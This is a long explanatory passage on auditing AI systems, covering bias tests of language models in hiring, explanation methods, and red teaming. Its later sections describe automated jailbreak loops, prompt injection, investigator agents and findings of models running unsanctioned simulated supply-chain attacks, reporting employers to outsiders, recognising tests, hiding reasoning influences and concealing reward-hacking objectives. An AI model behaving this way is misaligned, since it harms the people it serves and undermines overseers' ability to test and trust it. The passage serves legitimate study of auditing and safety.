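Recent paired tests give conflicting results on which groups language models favour. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points and also favoured white names. Of the twelve later models they tested for gender bias, ten favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap. They suggest that changes in how providers train models after 2023 reversed the earlier bias, but they tested only one model from before those changes.

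Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found the opposite result for gender when they asked models about pay. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, most of them older, estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the ordinary recruiter, estimated salaries $899 higher for men on average. Differences by race were less consistent.

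These two results could both be true, because a model could invite more women to interviews and still suggest lower pay for them. An auditor who measured only one of those decisions would miss the disparity in the other. The studies also used different signals of gender. Gao and colleagues changed only the name, while Keita and colleagues changed the name, title and pronouns and added stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

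To find out how much the descriptions mattered, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and combined each gender's name line with each gender's descriptions. Four models judged these versions. The male descriptions raised the estimated salary in every case. The male name line raised it for three of the four models acting as the ordinary recruiter, but for only one acting as the senior expert. Where the name line had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the difference in estimated salary. The rest came from the descriptions, whose wording a reader might take as information about the applicant's skills.

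The context in the prompt can also create a gap. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and several open-weight models. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With a simple hiring prompt, the models showed little bias. When the prompt included details that a real employer might add, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates.

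In their written reasoning, the models gave neutral-sounding explanations for decisions that varied with race or gender. An auditor who read these explanations without comparing matched pairs would have had no reason to suspect bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear gap by race or gender in a more recent group of models. They sent 40,726 hiring, lending and medical triage requests to two open-weight models (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three closed ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The applications carried names that signalled race and gender. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

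The estimate for yes-or-no decisions was precise enough to rule out an average gap of even 1 point across the five models. The ratings showed a slight advantage for Black names of 0.047 points on the five-point scale, but it was not statistically significant after the correction. The evidence from rankings was weaker. After adding more hiring data, the researchers could rule out a hiring penalty as large as one reported in Lukk's earlier study of charitable aid, but they could not rule out a penalty that large in lending or triage.

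In these rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 of a place on average. That was roughly twice the largest effect of race, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. An auditor who always listed the white-named candidate first could therefore have mistaken the effect of list order for racial bias. Rewording the instructions at first seemed to have an even larger effect, with Black-named candidates 0.32 points behind. But Black-named and white-named candidates had received different applications in that part of the study, and the gap almost vanished when Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications.

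The models tied all four applications in a ranking every time when the applications differed only in the names, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases, without any hint. The ties may therefore show only that identical applications look identical. To get useful rankings, the researchers mixed applications of different quality and balanced the names across them, so that no single request looked like an audit.

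These studies disagree partly because most of the models that Vohra and Ravikiran tested are newer. Their prompts were also minimal, like the simple ones with which Karvonen and Marks found little bias, so their results don't show how the same models would behave with a real employer's instructions. A provider might also answer an auditor differently from its ordinary customers.

### What a name conveys

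Names can suggest social class as well as race and sex, because parents' education and income affect what they call their children. A bias against a Black-sounding name could therefore partly be a bias against an assumed social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this with data on the education of mothers who chose each name, and found little relationship between the mothers' education and the name's callback rate. That is good evidence about the employers they tested, but a language model may have learned other associations from text.

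Names also suggest age, because they go in and out of fashion. Some of the names that Gao and colleagues used come from the 2004 experiment, which used names given to babies in the 1970s. A person born then would now be around 50, which is unusual for an entry-level applicant. The comparison within each pair is still fair if the white and Black names suggest the same age, but otherwise part of the measured gap could be a response to age. An auditor can reduce this problem by using many names for each group and checking whether a few of them produce most of the effect.

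The average result also describes only people with racially distinctive names, which Bertrand and Mullainathan noted many Black Americans don't have. They added that some employers may not notice a name or connect it with race. Their estimate could therefore differ from the effect of an employer knowing an applicant's race.

Removing names doesn't necessarily remove demographic information. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. The colleges were either historically Black, such as Howard University, or mostly white and of broadly similar standing, such as Georgetown. This was enough to bias some decisions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes research in which nine open-weight models could still infer demographic identity from the prose of résumés without identifying details.

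A college may signal prestige as well as race, and comparing outputs can't separate the two. Karvonen and Marks had stronger evidence that race was involved because they could change some models' internal workings. When they suppressed the signals associated with race, the difference between colleges shrank.

### Testing live services with constructed accounts

Social networks and shopping sites respond to a user's history, so an auditor can't test them just by changing the name on a form. Researchers instead create accounts, often called sock puppets, whose profiles and behaviour they control. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) explains that researchers often hide that these accounts are fake so that the service treats them normally.

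*You See It, They Don't* (2026) used four accounts to study whether Instagram shows different people different comments on the same post. The accounts represented a female Democrat, a female Republican, a male Democrat and a male Republican. Each had its own email address, an empty biography and a meaningless username, and all four had the same date of birth. The researchers set each account's gender in its settings and signalled its political preference only by following politicians from one party. They then collected recent posts from selected Instagram accounts and recorded the top comments shown to each of the four accounts.

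Following politicians was enough to change what the service displayed. The Republican accounts' feeds contained mostly Republican posts, and the Democratic accounts' feeds followed a similar pattern. The researchers could study the effect of party by comparing two accounts of the same gender, and the effect of gender by comparing two accounts of the same party.

With one account for each combination, however, an auditor cannot easily rule out chance. Two accounts with the same profile might also see different comments, because the service may run experiments on users or update its ranking between visits. The auditor can measure this variation by creating several accounts for each profile. A difference between profiles is evidence of different treatment only if it is larger than the usual difference between accounts with the same profile.

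Constructed accounts also behave more simply than real users. The audit of TikTok in *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) covered four topics in one location and collected its main data over ten days. Each simulated user had a single interest, whereas real teenagers have several, and a new account may not get the same recommendations as an old one. The researchers also had to keep TikTok from banning the accounts and monitor them continuously, which made a larger study difficult.

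AI agents could run many more accounts. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a language model controls each account according to a description of its user's gender, age, race, education, location and politics. This makes the accounts' behaviour more varied but complicates comparisons between them. If the agent clicks on different posts when given the profile of a 70-year-old woman, the service's recommendations will reflect those clicks. A difference between two accounts may then come from the agent's assumptions about older women rather than from how the service treats them.

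### Choosing queries to measure a gap with fewer of them

Even through an API, a precise comparison of groups can take thousands of queries. An auditor can use fewer by choosing each query to address what the previous answers left uncertain. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) works out the theory for the demographic parity gap. The auditor knows what family of models the system belongs to and keeps track of which models in that family agree with the answers so far. When all the remaining models have nearly the same gap, the auditor can stop without knowing which one is the real system.

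No auditor could list every possible large language model in this way. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea in BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), a method that measures the gap in accuracy between groups on systems that give scores, such as toxicity ratings for comments. For each group, the auditor computes the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If the AUC is 0.90 for comments about one group and 0.76 for comments about another, the gap is 0.14. Like equalized odds, this measure needs true labels.

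The auditor starts with a large pool of inputs whose labels and groups are known, and then follows these steps:

1. Send the system a small starting set that includes both groups and both labels.
2. Train two surrogate models to imitate the system's scores on every input queried so far, within a set tolerance. Train one to make the gap across the pool as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible.
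3. Use the two gaps as upper and lower bounds. If they are close enough, stop and report the midpoint.
4. Otherwise, have both surrogates score the inputs not yet queried. Send the system the inputs on which their scores differ most, and return to step 2.

Suppose the surrogates score a friendly comment 0.04 and 0.05 for toxicity, but score a comment that quotes a slur 0.2 and 0.9. The system's answer to the friendly comment would probably have little effect. Its answer to the other comment must differ from at least one surrogate's score, so that surrogate has to change in the next round, which usually brings the bounds closer together.

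Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on two systems. One was a hate-speech classifier that they had trained to be unfair, with a gap of about 0.14. The other was GPT-4.1-mini, which had to identify people's occupations from short biographies and had a gap between men and women of about 0.02 to 0.045. The surrogates were versions of BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018. They compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws inputs at random from each group. The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error fell below the target.

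| System | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest reduction in queries, a factor of 41, is for the classifier with an artificially severe bias. For the commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, BAFA needed about 80% fewer queries at the stricter target but only about 30% fewer at the looser one. The looser target is also not very informative for this model. Its gap is smaller than 0.05, so an auditor who guessed zero without sending any queries would have met the target.

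These counts come from experiments in which the researchers knew the true gap and could see when the error became small enough. A real auditor would have to rely on the distance between the two bounds. For the hate-speech classifier, the true gap lay between the bounds more than 95% of the time. It did so less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which BERT imitates less well. During roughly the first 100 queries, BAFA's estimates for that model were also worse than those from ordinary sampling. Hartmann and colleagues therefore treat the bounds as a practical guide to uncertainty and not as a guarantee when the surrogate and the system are very different.

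BAFA also replaces some of the querying with other work. The auditor must retrain the surrogates in every round, which takes time and specialised hardware, and each experiment used a pool of about 50,000 inputs with known labels and groups. This can be worthwhile for an auditor who pays for every query, but it doesn't help one who doesn't know which group people belong to.

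## Explaining decisions by varying the inputs

A paired test shows whether one chosen signal, such as a name, affects a decision. But an auditor may not know which signal to suspect, and a rejected applicant may want to know what on the form mattered. Explanation methods vary many parts of an input and record how the output changes. Most work with black-box access, though some need a great many queries.

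### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one decision at a time by fitting a simple model to the system's behaviour near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It has four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Create thousands of variants by removing random parts, and send each one to the system.
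3. Give each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted answers, and limit how many parts it can use.

The result is a short list of parts, each with a positive or negative score. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 variants per explanation in their main experiments and 5,000 in a speed test. At those rates, explaining 100 decisions would take 500,000 to 1.5 million queries.

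In one example, a classifier sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. This could not be seen from the accuracy figure. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

LIME's linear model may fit badly if the system behaves in a complicated way near the input. The auditor can check the fit on the variants and report it with the explanation. The scores also depend on which variants the auditor happens to draw, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in LIME's results. The auditor can run the method several times to see how much the scores vary.

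### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to AI systems in a method called SHAP. The players are the input's features, such as income and debt. The payoff is the difference between the system's output for this person and its average output. The value for feature i is:

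φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that doesn't include i. The term v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The formula gives the same result as introducing the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change in expected output when feature i is added.

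Suppose a lender approves a loan only if the applicant has a high income and low debt, and one applicant has both. The output is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and an unknown feature counts as failing its condition. If income is added first, the output stays at 0 because debt is still unknown. If income is added second, the output rises from 0 to 1. Income's value is the average of these two changes, one half, and debt gets the other half.

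Most systems can't process a form with missing fields, so SHAP fills them in from other people's records, called background data, and averages the outputs. Suppose half of those people have a high income and half, independently, have low debt. The expected output is 1/4 with nothing known, 1/2 with one feature known and 1 with both. Each feature now gets 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 3/8. Only the comparison point has changed, not the system or the applicant.

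The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature and exceeds a million for 20 features. Kernel SHAP, an approximation by Lundberg and Lee, samples some of the sets and estimates the Shapley values by regression. By default, the SHAP software uses 2,048 sets plus two for each feature, which makes 2,088 sets to explain one decision with 20 features. It fills in the features missing from each set using every background record, so 100 records would mean 208,800 queries. *KernelSHAP*, Seldon's documentation for another version of the software, describes a warning that appears if the background data exceeds 300 records.

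### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have altered the decision. For example, a lender might tell an applicant, "You would have received the loan if your income had been $45,000 instead of $38,000." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) to help people contest a decision or get a better result next time.

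Which change counts as smallest depends on how the auditor measures size. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score (LSAT) and race. For five students, they looked for the smallest change to these inputs that would produce an average prediction. Measuring changes by ordinary squared distance gave impossible results. One student needed a race of −0.3, on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant Black. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1 for race, another student needed a grade average of 8.4.

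They then used a distance measure that adjusts for how much each feature normally varies and favours changing few features. For one Black student, the resulting explanation changed the LSAT score from 28.0 to 33.5 and the student's race from Black to white.

If the smallest change includes race, the decision depended on race, but it may also have depended on race when the smallest change leaves race out. For example, the same network's explanations for the white students left race unchanged. With the final distance measure, the explanations didn't change any student's grade average either, although the other measures had shown that grade average affected the predictions.

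Wachter and colleagues found these changes using the network's gradients, which require white-box access. An auditor who can only query the system has to search for them. If only one number can vary and the decision flips only once, the auditor can repeatedly halve the range, and ten queries can locate an income threshold between $0 and $100,000 to within about $100. Searching over many features at once takes far more queries.

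Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, reduce the number of queries with a surrogate model that estimates the chance of approval for untested inputs. The auditor queries the input that seems most likely to improve on the best counterfactual so far, and needs only yes-or-no answers. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) also trains a surrogate near one input, and its method needed fewer queries than the two black-box methods it was compared with.

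### Surrogate models of the whole system

An auditor can also train a surrogate to imitate the whole system. The surrogate must be simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree or a sum of separate effects for each feature. Its rules or curves then describe the system's decisions in general.

An auditor who has records of past decisions can do this without querying the system. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) first tested the approach on a known rule that scores the risk that a person stopped by police has a weapon. The rule gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in clothing. They used it to score 126,457 records of police stops in New York, then trained a surrogate on the scores using 40 features. The surrogate recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other feature a weight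 of zero.

Tan and colleagues then studied COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They trained one model to imitate the score and another of the same form to predict who actually reoffended. The imitating model assigned more risk to Black defendants, and less to white defendants, than the second model. They note that the data on reoffending may itself reflect past discrimination.

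The records may also lack information that the system used. If that information helps to predict reoffending, both models will tend to make larger errors on the same people. Tan and colleagues found this pattern in the COMPAS data and concluded that important features were probably missing. The surrogate may then assign the effects of the missing features to those in the records.

### Why a score of zero doesn't clear a system

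Explanation methods can disagree even when each one works correctly. In the loan example, Shapley values give income and debt either 1/2 or 3/8 each, depending on the background. LIME can give each of them almost 1 if it puts very little weight on the variant that fails both conditions, because failing either condition alone turns an approval into a rejection. An auditor could therefore try several methods and report only the result that makes the system look best.

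A score of zero is particularly easy to misread. Suppose a hiring system gives these scores, and the background data contains equal numbers of all four kinds of applicant:

| | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicant | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| White applicant | 0.6 | 0.2 |

For a hypothetical Black applicant with a degree, adding race first raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.6, while adding it second lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4. The two changes cancel, so the Shapley value for race is zero. But a paired test would show that the same applicant would score 0.2 higher if white.

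Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers any method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output.
- **Linearity:** if the system simply adds up separate effects of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own effect.

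SHAP has both properties. Completeness alone can make a score misleading even when a system uses only one feature, because that feature's score must equal the output minus the average output. If the only feature is income and the output rises steeply with it, a person whose output is average still gets an income score of zero.

The theorem applies to model families flexible enough to include ordinary neural networks. For any score and any behaviour near the input, such a family contains a model with both. A user who sees only the score therefore can't reliably tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the feature matters at all. In the worst case, no rule for deciding from the scores does better than guessing.

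Some explanations can be right despite a worst-case result. SHAP, for example, describes linear models correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested real networks, ten for each of eight datasets, and compared the explanations with what happened when they changed each feature directly. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets, but not on images. An auditor can't tell whether an explanation is reliable without already knowing a lot about the system.

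They propose instead defining the question precisely and testing it with direct queries. In one example, an auditor tests whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a system that reads X-rays. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. For a single signal such as race, the direct test is a paired test.

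### Correlated features and unrealistic inputs

Correlations between features make it harder still to rule out the use of race. Suppose a system decides only by race, and in the auditor's records everyone of one race, and no one else, lives in one postcode. A surrogate that uses only the postcode will match every decision and give race a weight of zero. A system that uses only the postcode could produce the same records. To tell the two systems apart, the auditor must query combinations missing from the records, such as an applicant of another race from that postcode.

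SHAP's result in this case depends on how it fills in missing features. If it treats race and postcode as independent, it assigns the whole effect to race. If it accounts for their correlation, it assigns half to each because the postcode reveals the race, even though the system never uses the postcode. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual scores can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring such features as a group, which would show the auditor that race and postcode matter together but not which one the system uses.

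Treating features as independent also creates unrealistic inputs. SHAP may combine one person's age with another's work history, producing a 22-year-old with 30 years of experience. LIME may give the system a sentence with half its words missing. Guerrero and Rojas criticise both methods for using such inputs. The resulting explanation depends partly on how the system handles cases that never occur, which may have little to do with how it treats real applicants.

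An explanation can therefore hide a system's reliance on a protected attribute such as race or sex, either by accident or because the provider has arranged for the explanation to look harmless. A surrogate can hide this reliance and still appear accurate. If race changes 4% of decisions, a surrogate that ignores race can match the system on the other 96%. Casper and colleagues say that black-box explanations are often unreliable.

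### When explanations reduce the number of queries

Truthful explanations can still greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies a setting in which the provider returns an explanation with every answer, which gives the auditor more than black-box access. The auditor knows the type of model and wants to find out whether changing only one feature, such as sex, ever changes a decision. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. If the decision differs in 1% of pairs, testing about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one such pair.

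For a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, a single counterfactual explanation can show whether the system uses a feature such as sex. With ordinary straight-line distance, the smallest change that flips the decision alters each feature in proportion to its weight, so if sex doesn't change, its weight is zero. This is an exception to the warning by Wachter and colleagues, whose preferred distance can leave a feature unchanged even if the system uses it. The proof also requires that features can take any numerical value in the counterfactual, including fractional values for sex that would make no sense to an applicant.

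Yadav and colleagues also studied decision trees, which reach a decision through a series of questions about the features. The explanation is the input's path through the tree. In tests on three public datasets, the auditor needed 2 to 54 queries on average to find that the tree used the feature, compared with 9 to 905 for random testing. Explanations reduced the number of queries by a factor of about 4 to 33, depending on the tree. However, every tree tested used the feature, and proving that a feature is absent can require exploring the entire tree. The largest tree had 4,196 nodes.

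The number of queries an audit needs also depends on the type of explanation. An anchor describes a range of inputs around the original for which the decision stays the same. In the worst case, anchors don't reduce the number of queries for a linear classifier at all, but typical anchors more than halved it on an income dataset.

These savings depend on the provider telling the truth. Checking whether an anchor is accurate can take more queries than random testing, so Yadav and colleagues recommend auditing without explanations if the provider is likely to lie. Their proofs cover linear classifiers and decision trees, so an auditor can't assume similar savings for a language model.

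### Language models' explanations of themselves

A language model can explain its own decision, often in the same response, but the explanation is another output and may not describe what produced the decision, as Karvonen and Marks found in their hiring tests.

An auditor can vary the input to measure how often a model's stated reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. The auditor asks a question with and without a hint, keeps the cases in which the answer changed, and checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Some answers change by chance, so the auditor should also repeat the question without the hint to measure how often they do.

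Chen, Benton and colleagues ran this kind of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. An auditor who relied on the stated reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most cases.

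Both models date from early 2025, and the hints were artificial, so these rates may not apply to newer models or to hiring decisions. An auditor has good reason to run a paired test if a model says that race affected its decision, but still needs the test if the model doesn't mention race. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys explanations based on a model's internal workings, which auditors can't produce through queries alone.

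## Searching for harmful behaviour with people, programs and AI investigators

In red teaming, the auditor varies the input to find an answer that the system should never give. Explanation methods also vary the input, but they do so to learn why the system gave a particular answer. Because red teaming looks for the worst case, its results don't show how often ordinary users would encounter it.

Suppose one query in a million makes a chatbot give dangerous advice. Random sampling would take about 3 million queries to find one, but a search might take only 50, because the auditor can use each answer to choose the next query. If the chatbot refuses a direct request but partly answers one framed as a history question, the auditor can drop the first approach and work on the second. If 5 of those 50 queries succeed, the 10% success rate depends on the auditor's skill as well as on the system, so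 it doesn't show how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use.

A search of this kind relies on near misses to guide it towards harmful behaviour. If the behaviour appears only when the input contains an exact password, every other input gets an equally harmless answer, so the auditor can't tell which inputs are closer to triggering it. Barez and colleagues also warn that red teaming is not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its aims from the people who train and test it.

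### How automated red teaming works

People can do this work by hand, but a language model can write attacks much faster. Automated red teaming usually follows a loop:

1. The auditor sets a **goal**, such as getting instructions for making a poison.
2. An **attacker model** writes a prompt intended to achieve the goal.
3. The **target**, which is the system under audit, answers the prompt.
4. A **judge model** scores the answer, for example from 1 for a refusal to 10 for full compliance.
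5. The attacker model receives the answer and its score and writes the next attempt. The loop ends when a score passes a set threshold or the query budget runs out.

There are several kinds of attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) mentions adding text that pushes the model towards agreeing, encoding the request, and changing the system prompt or the randomness settings. Other attackers present the request as fiction or build up to it over several turns. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent will read.

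An auditor can also develop an attack on one model and use it on another, which is called a transfer attack. Some ways of constructing attacks need white-box access, so an auditor can use them on an open-weight model and then try the resulting attacks on a closed one.

### What a success rate depends on

Red teamers often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. If one attack method succeeds 65% of the time and another 40%, we can conclude that the first is better only if the two tests use comparable goals, define success in the same way, and give the attackers similar resources and information.

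Allowing more attempts can reverse the safety ranking of two models. Suppose model A has a 5% chance of giving a harmful answer on each try, whatever the goal, while model B always gives a harmful answer for 10% of goals and never for the others. With one try per goal, the attack success rate is 5% for A and 10% for B, so A looks safer. With ten tries per goal, where one success is enough, A's rate rises to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, while B's stays at 10%.

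The value of repeating a prompt depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At a temperature of zero, a repeated prompt should get the same answer, so repeating it adds nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures. The average success rate for a single try changed little except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of success varied much more from prompt to prompt as the temperature rose. This makes the single-try average a poorer guide to repeated attempts at higher temperatures.

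The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If an attacker first succeeds on the twentieth message of a conversation, the rate is 5% per message and 100% per conversation.

A long search will sometimes succeed by luck. If an attacker model writes 500 prompts and each has a 0.5% chance of working, there is a 92% chance that at least one will work. The auditor might report that prompt as a serious weakness, although it would fail 199 times out of 200 if reused. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each attack many times in fresh conversations and calculating its success rate, so that the auditor can distinguish an attack that works reliably from one that worked once.

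**The judge.** The simplest judge is a program that looks for phrases typical of a refusal and counts every other answer as a success. It would count nonsense as a success, or an answer that sounds willing but contains nothing dangerous. A stricter judge might require correct and usable instructions, which would give a lower success rate for the same answers. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most studies of this kind treat safety as refusing harmful requests, an assumption that other researchers increasingly question.

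Errors by the judge do more damage in a search than in a random sample. The attacker model keeps whatever scores well, so it may learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues tested one precaution, which is to use one model to guide the search and a different one to decide whether the best answer counts as harmful.

Some tests do not need a judge model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) studies reward hacking, which means satisfying the checks on a task while violating its intent. Human inspection and judge models can both be unreliable at detecting it. The method builds known shortcuts into the task so a program can check whether the agent used one. This makes the scoring more reliable but covers only the shortcuts the auditor built in.

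### A contest with thousands of people

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people try to make models misbehave. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that the contest relaunched in October offered $300,000 in prizes. Participants don't know which model they are attacking.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the results of one such contest, Hazard Hunt, which ran from November 16 to 27, 2026. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models, counting each message as one attempt. Of these, 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter of the participants, succeeded even once.

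People broke all 24 models that Gray Swan charted, with break rates per attempt ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If the attempts were spread evenly over the models, people broke even GPT-6.1 Terra several hundred times.

The 2.8% rate combines the attempts of experts with those of people who never succeeded. If only the 1,179 successful participants had entered, the rate would have been higher for the same models. The rate is more useful for comparing models in the same contest, provided that equally skilled people attacked each of them. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models in an earlier Gray Swan contest on indirect prompt injection, and they also found a weakness in every model.

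Gray Swan also uses attacks from the contests in its own tests. In its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, an attempt has a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Reusing attacks makes it easier to compare models, but it may make newer ones look safer than they are. Their providers may have trained them to resist similar attacks, while a person attacking the new model could adapt to its defences.

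### Investigator agents

An attacker model in the basic loop has one fixed goal. An investigator agent has a broader task, which is to question a model over many turns and find out how it behaves in a given kind of situation. One widely used tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. It works as follows:

1. A researcher writes a **seed instruction**, a short description of what to investigate. For example, the target might work as an agent at a fictional company, with a routine task and files that contain evidence of wrongdoing.
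2. An **auditor model** plans the scenario. It invents the company and its files, writes the target's system prompt, and creates simulated tools, such as an email program.
3. The auditor model talks to the target and makes up the results whenever the target uses a tool. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
4. A **judge model** reads the whole conversation and scores it on qualities such as deception and sycophancy.
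5. People read the conversations with the most worrying scores.

In the current version, described in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a conversation lasts up to 30 turns by default. The judge has 38 scoring dimensions and must cite specific messages to explain each score. A full audit with more than 170 built-in seeds typically takes a few hours. Providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, so an outside auditor might be unable to finish an audit.

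Anthropic's first test covered 14 models with 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of GPT-5, but it often speculated about whether it was being tested, which complicates the comparison. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional" and said reading the conversations was an important part of using the tool.

The average scores are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds. Two auditor models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, ran every seed on each target, and three judge models scored the 362 conversations per target. Anthropic says the absolute values are largely arbitrary because they depend on how many seeds could plausibly bring out a given behaviour. If a model averages 0.10 for deception on 111 seeds, adding 70 seeds that give it no reason to deceive would lower its average to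 0.06. Comparing models on the same seeds is more meaningful.

An investigator agent can also help explain a behaviour it finds. In Anthropic's first test, some models tried to report apparent wrongdoing by their fictional employers to outsiders. The researchers then changed one part of the scenario at a time. Models were much less likely to report anything when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, a change that reduced GPT-5's average score from about 0.25 to below 0.05. Some models tried to report companies even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy.

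The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used Petri to test models before their release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) tested whether the model, instructed only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, would attack systems outside the test. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) reported that the model created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It carried out such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

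Petri simulated all of these actions, so AISI could study them without harming anyone. The 29.2% applies to scenarios the auditors designed, and AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity.

Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A provider that designs the test and also scores well on it has a conflict of interest. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, partly so that others will see the tool's results as neutral.

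### Testing the investigators on planted behaviours

If an investigator agent finds nothing wrong with a commercial model, the model may be harmless or the agent may have missed something. Researchers can measure how much an auditor misses by planting a behaviour in a model and checking whether the auditor finds it. Marks and colleagues tested human teams this way in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, and three of four teams detected the objective without knowing in advance what it was. But people can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so it is hard to compare many tools this way.

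In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor instead, so they could repeat the test thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, appear only in particular contexts.

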